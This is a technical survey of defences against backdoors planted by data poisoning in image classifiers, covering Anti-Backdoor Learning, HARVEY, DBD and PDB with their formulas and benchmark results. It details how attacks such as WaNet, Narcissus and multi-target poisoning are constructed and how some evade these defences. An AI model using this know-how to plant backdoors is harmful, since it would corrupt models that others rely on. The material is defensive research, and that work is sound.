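# Backdoor defences that change training, depend on architecture, or fine-tune afterwards

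## What a backdoor is and what each kind of defence needs

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour, learned in training, that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On every other input the model behaves normally, so its owner has no obvious reason to suspect anything. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave an early example using a network that reads American road signs. Their trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs, yet its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

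Attackers often plant a backdoor by data poisoning, in which they alter a small part of the training set so that the model learns the backdoor during ordinary training. Some defences change how the model trains. Others repair the finished model using a component that only certain networks contain, or fine-tune it by training it a little further on trusted data. These methods differ a good deal in what they require, and one that works well in a laboratory may be useless to someone who never sees the training data.

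### A poisoned dataset, worked through

CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, holds 50,000 small training images and 10,000 test images, divided equally among ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label images "aeroplane" on demand. The attacker picks 500 training images from the other classes, stamps a small patch in the corner of each, and changes their labels to "aeroplane". The poisoning rate, which is the share of training images altered, is then 1%. Because only the patch connects a picture of a frog to the label "aeroplane", a network that fits the training data learns to rely on the patch.

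The first of two measures of the result is clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test images that the network classifies correctly. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) ran this attack at 1% on ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, and measured a clean accuracy of 94.52% on 10,000 test images. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large shared benchmark for attacks and defences, measured 93.65% for a closely related network trained on unpoisoned data, so clean accuracy does not reveal the backdoor.

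The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define it as

ASR = Pr( f(T(x)) = t, given that y ≠ t ),

where x is a test image, y its true label, T the operation that adds the trigger, f the network and t the target class. The condition y ≠ t removes the 1,000 test images that really show aeroplanes, since a network that calls an aeroplane an aeroplane has not been fooled. That leaves 9,000 images to stamp and count. Min and colleagues report an ASR of 100% for the patch attack, which on this count means all 9,000. A subtler attack at the same poisoning rate reached 79.54%, or roughly 7,159.

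Definitions of the ASR vary slightly. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that does not exclude images from the target class. If the target class is aeroplane, an accurate network with no backdoor would score about 10% on CIFAR-10 under this formula, because it would correctly classify the aeroplane images that contain the trigger. Whether a small ASR after a repair indicates a remaining backdoor can therefore depend on the formula used.

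### Dirty labels, clean labels and the attacks that recur

The example above is a dirty-label attack, meaning that the attacker changes the labels of the altered images. A person looking at them would see frogs labelled as aeroplanes. Four attacks of this type are used repeatedly to test defences.

- BadNets, the attack of Gu and colleagues, stamps a small fixed patch on each image.
- Blended mixes a faint pattern into the picture instead of covering part of it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, needed only about 50 altered samples in a face-recognition set of some 600,000 to pass 90% success.
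- WaNet bends the image slightly along a fixed, smooth distortion and adds no visible content. In an inspection test by Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, people misjudged 28% of the images, against 7.7% at most for four older triggers.
- SSBA, the sample-specific backdoor attack, hides a different invisible noise pattern in every image. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, designed it to defeat defences that look for one pattern common to all the poisoned images.

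Wrong labels make an attacker's poisoned images easier to find. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, then used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each label fitted its image. The 300 worst fits included about 20 of the poisoned images, which were plainly mislabelled.

A clean-label attack avoids this by altering only images that already belong to the target class, so their labels are correct. But if the target class is aeroplanes, the network can recognise the poisoned images by their wings and has little reason to learn the trigger. When Turner and colleagues simply restricted the patch attack to correctly labelled images, it failed. Even at 25% poisoning, the success rate passed 50% for only one class. Three attacks get round this problem.

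- The label-consistent attack (LC), from Turner and colleagues, first distorts the chosen images just enough to make them hard to classify, then adds the trigger, which becomes the easier thing to learn.
- SIG adds a faint wave of stripes to target-class images. Its inventors, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, had to alter a large share of the class. In their handwritten-digit tests, which used a gradual brightness ramp in place of stripes, success fell quickly once the share dropped below 20%.
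- Narcissus computes a trigger that itself resembles the target class from the network's point of view. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, altered 0.05% of the Tiny-ImageNet training data, about 50 images in 100,000, and sent 85.81% of triggered test images to the target class. Earlier clean-label attacks managed 1.72% at the same rate.

Poisoning rates for dirty-label and clean-label attacks are not directly comparable. On CIFAR-10, a 1% rate means 500 poisoned images for both, but a clean-label attacker must take all 500 from the target class, which has 5,000 images, and so poisons a tenth of that class. A clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 therefore cannot poison more than 10% of the training set.

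### What the attacker controls

An attacker who controls only data is the weakest kind and probably the most common worry. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) describes the typical case, in which a company gathers training examples from many users or from social media and the attacker contributes some of them. Adding more poisoned examples means creating more fake accounts and evading more moderation, so a realistic attacker poisons only a small fraction of the data. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker like this who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set.

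A stronger attacker runs the training. Gu and colleagues considered a customer who sends a network design to an outside firm and gets back trained weights, the numbers that determine the network's behaviour. The firm may poison the data, change the training settings or write the weights by hand. The customer checks only the network's accuracy on held-out images, and a backdoored network passes that check. Somebody who publishes a model for others to download can do all of this and also choose the design. An attacker can also change the weights after training. Abbasi and colleagues list attacks that edit a released file or flip single bits in a computer's memory, which inspecting the training data would not reveal.

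WaNet is hard to place on either side of this divide. Nguyen and Tran gave their attacker total control of training, which the attacker used to add images with random distortions and correct labels so that the network would respond only to one exact distortion. Min and colleagues nonetheless include WaNet among their data-poisoning attacks. In their tests at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, its ASR was only 16.56% before any defence, so a low ASR after a defence is weak evidence that the defence worked.

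### Three defenders

The in-house trainer collects data, perhaps from strangers, and runs the training. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, a training-time defence from 2026, makes the usual assumptions that the defender has full control over training, does not know whether the data are poisoned, and has no additional samples. In principle this defender can use any kind of defence, but fine-tuning needs clean data, and a trainer whose only dataset is suspect must find some elsewhere or inspect images by hand. Inspection will catch a frog labelled as an aeroplane, but it may well miss a clean-label poison, because the label matches the image.

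The downloader takes a finished model from a public repository. According to *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* (2024), this defender cannot control the training but can modify the model. Training-time defences cannot be used because the training is over, which is why Nguyen and Tran exclude them. The downloader must also accept the publisher's architecture and supply clean data for any repair.

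The renter sends data to a commercial service and trains through its interface. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that such services offer a fixed set of operations, and that engineers can neither observe the training closely nor modify it. The renter's other options depend on whether the threat comes from the platform or the data. If the platform is malicious but the renter's own data are clean, the renter can use the complete dataset to repair the returned weights. If the platform is honest but the data came from strangers, the renter can filter the data before uploading them, but has no guaranteed clean set. If the service keeps the weights and returns only predictions, the renter cannot repair the weights and can only screen inputs for triggers as they arrive.

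Surveys disagree about which users are worst placed to defend against a backdoor. *Backdoor Learning* (2020) ranks users of third-party models below users of third-party platforms. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) ranks customers who outsource training last, because they usually lack expertise and computing power. The rankings measure different things. Customers who outsource training may have more data than users who download a model, but be less able to use it.

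| Kind of defence | What it needs | In-house trainer | Downloader | Renter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering data before training | The full training set, often some clean data | Yes | No | Yes, against poisoned data but not a malicious platform |
| Training-time defence | The full training set and control of training | Yes | No | No |
| Architecture-dependent repair | The weights, a particular component, usually clean data | If the network has the component | If the network has the component | If the service returns the weights and the network has the component |
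| Fine-tuning | The weights and clean data | With clean data | With clean data | With clean data, if the service returns the weights |

The 32 defences catalogued by Wu and colleagues broadly follow this pattern. The training-time methods take the poisoned dataset as input, and most of the post-training methods take the model plus a small clean subset. The exceptions include a pruning method, which deletes parts of the network and needs only the weights.

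Researchers set the size of the clean subset, called the clean-data budget, more by convention than by evidence. Min and colleagues set aside 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 1,000 images. Wu and colleagues used 5%, or 2,500 images, and *TARE* (2026), a recent study of how much defences reduce accuracy, still uses 5%. Finding 2,500 trustworthy images may be easy for a hobby project but harder for medical scans that need a specialist's label.

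### The claim of 2023 and how to test it

Min and colleagues argued that most existing defences are hard to put into practice. They said that training-time methods require complicated changes to training and more computation, especially for large models, and that pruning methods depend on the architecture and on careful settings. For example, they could not apply a leading pruning defence directly to a Swin Transformer, a newer design, because the defence's published code works only on batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside many image networks. They considered fine-tuning more practical because it is easy to use with almost any network and takes little computation. However, they found that plain fine-tuning fails when the poisoning rate is low, so they proposed an improved version, Feature Shift Tuning.

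"Hard to deploy" covers two different situations. Someone who downloads or rents a model cannot use a training-time defence, however good it is. Someone who trains a model in-house can use one, though it is laborious, and faces exactly the data-poisoning attacks on which Min and colleagues concentrate. For in-house trainers, the case against training-time defences therefore has to rest on how much work they take and how well they perform compared with fine-tuning. Three measures make this comparison possible.

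Deployability is whether a given defender can use the method and how much must change for it to run. It covers what access to data and weights the method needs, how much clean data it requires, which architectures it works on, and how much new code and how many new settings an engineer must maintain.

Computational overhead is the extra time and memory a defence needs. The natural unit is a multiple of an ordinary training run for a training-time method, and the number of passes over the clean subset for fine-tuning. That subset is usually small. For example, ten passes over 1,000 images process 10,000 images, a fifth of a single pass over CIFAR-10. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 defence papers, found that the papers almost never report computational overhead.

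Robustness across attack settings is how reliably the defence lowers the ASR, without ruining clean accuracy, as the attack, poisoning rate, dataset and architecture vary. It includes robustness to adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. An average ASR can hide a complete failure against one attack. For example, a defence that lowers the ASR to 0% for nine attacks but leaves it at 100% for a tenth has an average ASR of 10%.

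Combined scores need similar care. Wu and colleagues report a defence effectiveness rate:

DER = (drop in ASR − drop in clean accuracy + 1) / 2,

with any negative drop counted as zero. If a repair cuts the ASR from 100% to 5% and clean accuracy from 94.5% to 92.5%, the score is (0.95 − 0.02 + 1) / 2, or 0.965. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, not zero. One that removes the backdoor entirely but costs ten points of clean accuracy scores 0.95, although many owners would refuse to use the resulting model. Nor does a low ASR mean that the model now gives the right answer, since a repaired network may stop calling the patched frog an aeroplane and call it a cat. Wu and colleagues therefore also record robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the network assigns to their true class, and they found that recovering the true label was harder on datasets with more classes.

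## Anti-Backdoor Learning, which unlearns suspect examples during training

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) proposed a defence that needs no clean data. The defence, ABL, trains a network on a suspect dataset, picks out a few images that the network learns unusually fast, and later trains the network to forget them.

### Two weaknesses of a backdoor

Training a classifier means reducing its loss, which measures how badly its prediction for an example fits the example's label. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn, trained a small image network called WideResNet-16-1, and tracked the average loss of clean and poisoned images separately. Under all nine attacks, the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the training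 set). Stronger attacks and higher poisoning rates made it fall even faster.

This is not very surprising, because a patch that always comes with the label "aeroplane" is easier to learn than the features that identify some frogs. Li and colleagues argue that attackers cannot readily avoid this by making the trigger harder to learn, because the attack would then either fail or need many more poisoned images.

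They also observed that the backdoor is tied to one target class. The model learns the same link between trigger and label from every poisoned image, so breaking the link on a few images may break it for all of them.

Li and colleagues rejected the simpler defence of deleting the images with the lowest loss after a few epochs. Some poisoned images keep a high loss even when the average for poisoned images is low, and certain attacks still succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. After about 20 epochs, many clean images also reach a low loss, so this defence would delete them too.

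### The two-stage loss

For an image with label y, let ℓ be the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to y. Ordinary training minimises the average of ℓ over the whole training set D. ABL minimises two other quantities, one after the other:

Stage 1: L = mean over D of [ sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ ]

Stage 2: L = (mean of ℓ over D_c) − (mean of ℓ over D_b)

Here γ is a threshold, set to 0.5, D_b is the set of isolated images, and D_c is everything else.

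Stage 1, called local gradient ascent, lasts 20 of the 100 epochs. While an image's loss is above 0.5, the sign is positive and training lowers the loss as usual. Once the loss drops below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability p of about 61% for the image's label, so the network never becomes very confident about a typical clean image. Poisoned images get past the threshold because their loss drops so quickly. Cross-entropy probably helps to keep them below it, since the upward push on an image is proportional to 1 − p. An image that the network already labels with 99% confidence gets about a fortieth of the push it would get at the threshold.

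After epoch 20, ABL isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss. In stage 2, called global gradient ascent, it lowers the loss on the remaining images and raises it without limit on the isolated ones.

According to the paper's appendix, Li and colleagues first trained for 60 ordinary epochs on the full dataset to recover clean accuracy, although the formula suggests that unlearning begins at once. They unlearned only in the last 20 epochs, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) of 0.0001, compared with 0.1 in stage 1. The network therefore has plenty of time to learn the backdoor before ABL removes it.

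### Why 500 images can be enough

Suppose 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images carry a patch and the label "aeroplane". ABL isolates 1% of the training set, or 500 images. When Li and colleagues tested this with the patch attack, all the isolated images were poisoned. Without local gradient ascent, only 26% were, which would be 130 of the 500. Even if every isolated image is poisoned, 4,500 poisoned images remain among the other 49,500, or 9.1% of the images ABL treats as clean.

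Throwing away the 500 isolated images and retraining therefore does not remove the backdoor, and Li and colleagues confirmed that the ASR stayed at 100%. They tried nine other remedies with the same 1% isolation, including shuffling the labels of the isolated images and fine-tuning on the rest. None brought the ASR below 99.9%, whereas ABL reduced it to 3.04%.

The stage 2 formula accounts for much of the difference. It averages over each set separately, so each isolated image has a weight of 1/500, which is 99 times the 1/49,500 weight of any other image. The 4,500 remaining poisoned images have a total weight of 4,500/49,500, or 0.09, while the isolated images have a total weight of 1. By this count, training pushes the model to unlearn the patch eleven times as strongly as it pushes the model to learn it.

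The same weighting magnifies the effect of isolation mistakes, because a clean image in the isolated set also counts 99 times as much as an image outside it. Li and colleagues found that isolating more images lowered the ASR further but reduced clean accuracy. Isolation rates below 5% worked reasonably well.

### The original results

Li and colleagues tested ABL against ten attacks on CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning. The mean ASR fell from 97.73% to 7.69%. The best rival, a fine-tuning method called neural attention distillation that was given 5% of clean data, reduced it to 20.40%. Mean clean accuracy was 84.76% with ABL, 80.37% with the rival and 83.55% with no defence. Unlearning probably explains little of ABL's gain over the undefended networks, because ABL's 60 middle epochs used data augmentation (random crops, flips and similar changes to the images) and the undefended training did not.

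The ASR was below 0.1% for four attacks, including the clean-label attacks SIG and LC, but 29.81% for a composite attack that builds its trigger by mixing ordinary image features. For Blended, it was 16.23%, compared with 4.56% under neural attention distillation. Li and colleagues suspect that a trigger blended into the background is hard to isolate because clean images can contain similar patterns.

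They also varied the poisoning rate while still isolating only 1% of the images. The attacks in these tests included Trojan, which computes a patch that strongly activates chosen neurons, and Dynamic, which generates a different trigger for each image.

| Attack | ASR after ABL, 1% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 50% poisoned | 70% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.01% | 3.04% | 4.98% | 5.02% |
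| Trojan | 3.16% | 3.81% | 16.11% | 29.29% |
| Blended | 8.58% | 16.23% | 27.28% | 62.28% |
| Dynamic | 13.36% | 18.46% | 25.74% | 69.36% |

The results at high poisoning rates are mostly of theoretical interest since, as Li and colleagues remark, nobody should train on a dataset that is 70% poison. The results at 1% matter more because Min and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning fails at low poisoning rates, whereas ABL did slightly better at 1% than at 10%.

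However, 1% is also the poisoning rate at which ABL isolates as many images as are poisoned, and ABL assumes a higher rate. The Narcissus attack worked at a rate of 0.05%, which on CIFAR-10 would be 25 images, so at least 475 of the 500 isolated images would be clean. Four of the six attacks that Li and colleagues tried at 0.5% had an ASR close to 100%, so a rate below 1% does not always weaken an attack. If the dataset contains no poison, ABL still unlearns 500 images, though on CIFAR-10 this lowered clean accuracy by less than one point.

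### When the poison is slow to learn

In most cases, Wu and colleagues clearly saw networks learn poisoned images first, as ABL assumes, and the effect grew with the poisoning rate and the strength of the trigger. The exception was BadNets, where networks sometimes learned poisoned images more slowly than clean ones, although the finished network had a high ASR. They suspect that data augmentation damages its small trigger patch during training. ABL turns augmentation off while it isolates images, which may be why Li and colleagues did not see this problem. Leaving it on could make ABL isolate the wrong images.

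An attacker can also slow the network's learning of the backdoor. Li and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that an attack might keep the loss of its poisoned images high, but they knew of no way to do this without controlling the training. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) showed that altering the data is enough. Its attacks use one trigger but several target classes, and the image's true class determines the target. For example, the network might learn to label a frog with the trigger as a ship, and a cat with the trigger as a truck. It has to recognise the frog before it can apply the rule, so it cannot learn the backdoor much earlier than its ordinary task.

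Wang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned. The loss on poisoned images dropped rapidly only when there was a single target class, and with ten targets it was higher than the loss on clean images. ABL and five other defences each cut the ASR of the single-target attack from 97.4% to below 12.1%. None of the six was reliably effective against several target classes, and Wang and colleagues attribute ABL's failure to the model no longer learning poisoned images faster than clean ones. Using more targets also weakens the attack when few images are poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, an attack with ten targets succeeded 43.8% of the time, compared with 87.8% for one target. Choosing the targets carefully makes up part of the difference, and Wang and colleagues report improvements of up to 28%.

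ABL can also fail against ordinary attacks if the network is not trained from scratch. Many trainers download a pretrained encoder, the large part of a network that turns an image into features, and train only the last few layers on their own data. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried ABL in this setting on a dataset of German traffic signs. The layers learned all the images quickly, and they learned BadNets images at about the same pace as clean ones and Blended images more slowly.

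With this way of training, ABL isolated 392 images in each test, none of them poisoned. For BadNets, clean accuracy fell from 77.51% to 46.70%, while the attack success rate fell only from 91.12% to 64.92%. When Zhang and colleagues raised the isolation rate to 20%, ABL isolated 7,841 images, of which 146 were poisoned, and clean accuracy dropped to 14.26%.

### Retests on other networks

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) retested ABL on networks trained from scratch, using six attacks that each had one target class. Most of the attacks used a poisoning rate of 10%. The table gives clean accuracy averaged over the attacks and the ASR of the attack that ABL handled worst.

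| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy with ABL | Highest ASR with ABL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-16-1 | 89.6% | 82.8% | 10.3% (Blended) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.7% | 88.5% | 55.8% (WaNet) |
| Traffic signs, WideResNet-16-1 | 96.7% | 94.1% | 31.7% (Blended) |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 97.3% | 93.3% | 99.9% (WaNet) |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 57.0% | 47.2% | 100.0% (Blended) |

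ABL again suppressed most attacks on WideResNet-16-1, the network Li and colleagues had used for their CIFAR-10 tests, but on larger networks it sometimes had no effect on Blended or WaNet attacks. It lowered clean accuracy by several points on every network.

Although Zhao and Wressnegger were promoting a competing method, they gave ABL an advantage by trying six values of the threshold γ against each attack and keeping the best result. A real trainer does not know the trigger, so cannot measure the ASR to choose γ this way. Li and colleagues had reported that the threshold hardly matters, since values from 0.5 to 1.5 all gave perfect isolation, but they checked this only with BadNets. Zhao and Wressnegger found that the best value depends on the attack.

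Anti-Backdoor Learning adds several settings that the trainer has to choose: the threshold, when to isolate images, how many to isolate, when to use augmentation, and how long and how strongly to unlearn. Wang and colleagues found that the published code's learning rate for unlearning greatly reduced the accuracy of an unpoisoned model, so they lowered it to 0.0001.

Computation is a smaller concern. Zhao and Wressnegger measured 0.56 hours for ABL on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.52 for ordinary training, and 3.48 hours compared with 3.19 on Tiny-ImageNet. These times are for a single run, and a search over six thresholds would multiply them.

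ABL as a whole requires full control of training, but its unlearning step alone can help someone who has downloaded a finished model and has some clean data. With 500 clean images, Li and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to reconstruct a likely trigger from a finished model, then applied gradient ascent to images with that trigger. The ASR fell from 100% to 0.12% for BadNets and to 1.17% for Blended. The Blended result is much better than ABL achieved during training, but it requires clean data, which ABL was meant to do without.

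### Successors

Later methods mostly try to isolate the poison more accurately. In *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense*, Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023) point out that sorting once by loss is bound to make errors, because some poisoned images keep a high loss and average loss differs between classes. Their method uses local gradient ascent only for a first guess, treating the 1% of images with the lowest loss as suspect and the 20% with the highest as trusted. It then finds the internal signals that differ most between the two groups, re-sorts the whole dataset by those signals, and adds the newly cleared images to the trusted group. After eight rounds on CIFAR-10, it had found 99.95% of poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged 0.06% of clean ones. With 2,500 poisoned images in 50,000, that would mean missing one or two and losing fewer than 30 clean images.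 But the initial guess alone takes 200 epochs, ten times as many as in ABL.

ESTI, a 2025 method that *TimeGuard* (2026) adapts to time-series forecasting, also splits the data repeatedly by loss. It then trains a trap model that assigns the suspected poisoned examples to a separate label.

Zhao and Wressnegger's method, HARVEY, trains a model to be good at the backdoor and bad at everything else. It starts with the half of the dataset that an ordinary network learns best. Over 20 rounds, it trains a new model on the suspect images, makes it unlearn the others, and sorts the dataset again. The sorting uses a loss proportional to 1 − p, which has a fixed range, so HARVEY can split the images at the midpoint, where p is 50%. HARVEY then uses an early version of the model to recover clean images of the target class that were flagged by mistake, and trains a fresh network on all the images that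 passed.

HARVEY kept the ASR below 2% in all 30 combinations of attack, dataset and network in the main comparison, and average clean accuracy stayed within one point of the undefended networks. It took 0.95 hours on CIFAR-10, nearly twice as long as ordinary training. Zhao and Wressnegger also tested it by filling part of the dataset with copies of a single clean image, which a network learns as easily as a trigger. The ASR rose to at most 2.57%, but clean accuracy fell to between 88% and 92%. HARVEY still depends on the network learning poisoned images more easily than clean ones. Every attack in these tests had a single target class, so HARVEY remains untested against the multi-target attacks that defeated ABL.

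## Training in separate stages or with a defensive trigger

ABL and its successors search the training set for images that a network learns too easily, so attacks that are slow to learn can defeat them. Two other defences do not depend on learning speed, but they change training more. The decoupling-based backdoor defence (DBD) splits training into three stages and hides the labels during the first. In the proactive defensive backdoor (PDB) method, the trainer plants a second backdoor that overrides the attacker's.

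### Why poisoned images cluster

To fit the labels, ordinary supervised training adjusts a network's final layers together with its feature extractor, the large part that turns a picture into numerical features. In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained networks this way on CIFAR-10 images poisoned with BadNets and the label-consistent attack. When they plotted the features in two dimensions, the poisoned images formed a separate cluster under both attacks.

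Images with the attacker's patch cluster together in feature space largely because of their labels. If an attacker adds a patch to some images of frogs, cats and trucks and labels them all "aeroplane", the network can fit those labels only by giving the patch a strong effect on the features. Training then pulls the patched frogs away from the other frogs and towards the patched trucks.

Huang and colleagues then trained a feature extractor on the same images without any labels, using a self-supervised method called SimCLR. It makes two random variations of each image by cropping, flipping, recolouring and blurring it, and trains the network to recognise that they belong together. For two variations i and j of the same image, the loss is

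L = −ln [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ],

where s is the similarity of two sets of features, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over every variation k in the batch except i itself. The loss is low when i is much more similar to j than to anything else.

This formula does not link a patch to the label "aeroplane". A small patch is also a poor clue for matching variations, since cropping may remove it from one and blurring may damage it. The network relies mainly on shapes and colours, and a patched frog image ends up near the other frog images.

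Poisoned images from the label-consistent attack scatter too, which is less obvious because they all come from the target class. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the images' distortion, which makes them resemble several other classes to a network.

### The three stages of DBD

DBD begins by training with SimCLR on the whole suspect dataset, without labels. Huang and colleagues train for 100 epochs instead of the 1,000 in their preliminary experiment, because they need features that are free of the backdoor, not the best possible ones. Two other self-supervised methods worked about as well.

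In the next stage, DBD freezes the feature extractor and trains only the final layers for ten epochs, now using all the labels. A patched frog labelled "aeroplane" sits among frogs in the feature space, so its label looks like a simple mistake. DBD therefore borrows a loss designed for mislabelled data, symmetric cross-entropy. It adds the ordinary cross-entropy to a version with the label and the prediction swapped. If p is the probability that the network gives to an image's label, the loss with Huang and colleagues' weights comes to

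L = 0.1 × (−ln p) + c × (1 − p),

where c is a constant that arises because computers cannot take the logarithm of zero.

Ordinary cross-entropy has its largest gradients on images whose labels fit the network's predictions worst, so the network gradually learns wrong labels. Symmetric cross-entropy adds a term that swaps the label and the prediction. This term's gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the given label, so it is about 25 times smaller at p = 1% than at p = 50%. This probably explains why Huang and colleagues found a much wider gap in loss between clean and poisoned images with symmetric cross-entropy.

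DBD then treats the 50% of images with the lowest loss as credible and keeps their labels. On CIFAR-10, this is 25,000 images. Of the 2,500 poisoned images in each dirty-label test, 8 remained in the credible half for BadNets, 6 for Blended and 38 for WaNet. For the label-consistent attack, 13 of 1,250 remained.

The last stage trains the whole network on both halves of the data but keeps labels only for the credible images. It uses MixMatch, a semi-supervised method in which the network predicts labels for the unlabelled images and trains on those predictions. Without its false label, a patched image of a frog can serve as an ordinary picture of a frog. On CIFAR-10 this stage lasts 190 epochs, and DBD reselects the credible half after each one.

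Huang and colleagues tested how much each stage contributes. When they replaced the self-supervised features with features from supervised training, the ASR was at least 98% for all four attacks. When they stopped after the second stage, the ASR was 5–7%, but clean accuracy was only about 82%. The semi-supervised stage raised clean accuracy to 91–92% and brought the ASR below 2%.

### DBD's original results and cost

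The main tests used ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 5%, or 2.5% for the label-consistent attack. On CIFAR-10, DBD reduced the ASR from at least 98% to at most 1.73%. Huang and colleagues' figures show that clean accuracy fell by 2.0 to 3.1 points under dirty-label attacks, although they describe the loss as less than two points. Under one version of the label-consistent attack, accuracy fell by 5.2 points. On a 30-class subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the ASR was at most 0.33% and accuracy stayed within about one point of the undefended network's.

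These results are impressive for a defence that uses no clean data. Neural attention distillation, a fine-tuning method that was also the best of the defences compared with ABL, still left an ASR of up to 9.49% on CIFAR-10 and 31.43% on the ImageNet subset, even with 5% of clean data and settings tuned for each attack.

DBD's drawback is that it takes more computation than standard training. Huang and colleagues estimate that SimCLR takes roughly four times as much computation as standard training, the filtering stage 60% as much, and MixMatch twice as much. If these figures describe whole stages, DBD takes as much computation as 6.6 ordinary training runs. If they describe single epochs, the total is closer to four runs, given the number of epochs in each stage. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov list a slowdown of 3 to 12 times, along with new settings for both the self-supervised and the semi-supervised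 stage.

### A backdoor planted by the defender

*Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor* (Wei, Zha and Wu, 2024) relies on the fact that a trainer can plant a stronger backdoor than an attacker who controls only some of the data, because the trainer can use a large, obvious trigger and show it to the network as often as necessary. The method, PDB, does not try to find the poisoned images.

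The defensive trigger is a 7-by-7-pixel square near the edge of the image. Its pixels have a value of 2, outside the normal range of 0 to 1. No ordinary image can contain that value, so an attacker should be unable to copy the trigger in a poisoned image.

The defensive backdoor also has to preserve the right answer. Wei and colleagues number the classes from 0 to K − 1 and move every label up by one:

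h(y) = (y + 1) mod K, which the trainer reverses with h⁻¹(y) = (y − 1) mod K.

CIFAR-10 has ten classes (K = 10), numbered 0 to 9. The trainer stamps the defensive trigger on a set of clean images and moves each label up by one, so a stamped frog (6) is labelled "horse" (7) and a stamped truck (9) wraps round to "aeroplane" (0). The network then trains on these images together with the whole suspect dataset. Each epoch includes every stamped image five times, and a further loss term trains the network on the stamped images again with random noise added.

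The network also learns the attacker's backdoor, which might be a patch meant to make it classify any image as an aeroplane. To use the network safely, the operator must stamp the defensive trigger on every incoming image and move the predicted label down by one.

| Incoming image | Network's output after stamping | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| Clean frog | Horse (7) | Frog (6) |
| Clean truck | Aeroplane (0) | Truck (9) |
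| Frog with the attacker's patch, defensive trigger dominates | Horse (7) | Frog (6) |
| Frog with the attacker's patch, attacker's trigger dominates | Aeroplane (0) | Truck (9) |

A low ASR for PDB does not show that the defensive trigger overrides the attacker's. As the last row shows, even if the attacker's trigger completely controls the network, moving the label down turns "aeroplane" into "truck", and the attack does not count as a success. One of Wei and colleagues' tests implies that they measured the ASR after this step. In that test the attacker also moved labels up by one, so both triggers were meant to produce the same output, yet the average ASR was below 1.5%.

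Wei and colleagues have some direct evidence of suppression. For BadNets, they measured how much the attacker's patch changed the signals inside the network, and the change was much smaller once they added the defensive trigger. But an attacker who knew the label shift could label the poisoned images "car", so that moving the label down would produce "aeroplane". Their tests of adaptive attacks used patches as large as 10 by 10 pixels and poisoned up to 30% of the data, and the ASR stayed below 1%, but they did not include this attack.

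### What PDB needs in training and in use

Unlike DBD, which produces an ordinary network, PDB produces one that is safe only when the operator applies its stamping and relabelling steps. Without them, the attacker's trigger works as before. Anyone who publishes the weights must therefore also publish the defensive trigger and the label shift, and rely on every user to apply both. The stamping must happen after the software converts an image to numbers, because a standard image file cannot store a pixel value of 2. These steps add little computation, because the network still processes each image only once.

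PDB also needs clean data during training. Wei and colleagues set aside 10% of the training set, which on CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images, five times as many as Min and colleagues used for fine-tuning. They also tried images from a generative model, which gave an average accuracy of 91.24% and an ASR of 0.78%, compared with 91.45% and 0.40% for real images. Generated images would help less with specialised data, such as medical scans, unless the trainer had a trustworthy generator for the same kind of image.

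The position and size of the trigger affect accuracy. Stamping it in the centre of the picture instead of a corner lowered accuracy by about four points. With a single-pixel trigger, accuracy fell to between 49% and 58%, presumably because the network often failed to detect the trigger and the operator then moved down a label that was already correct.

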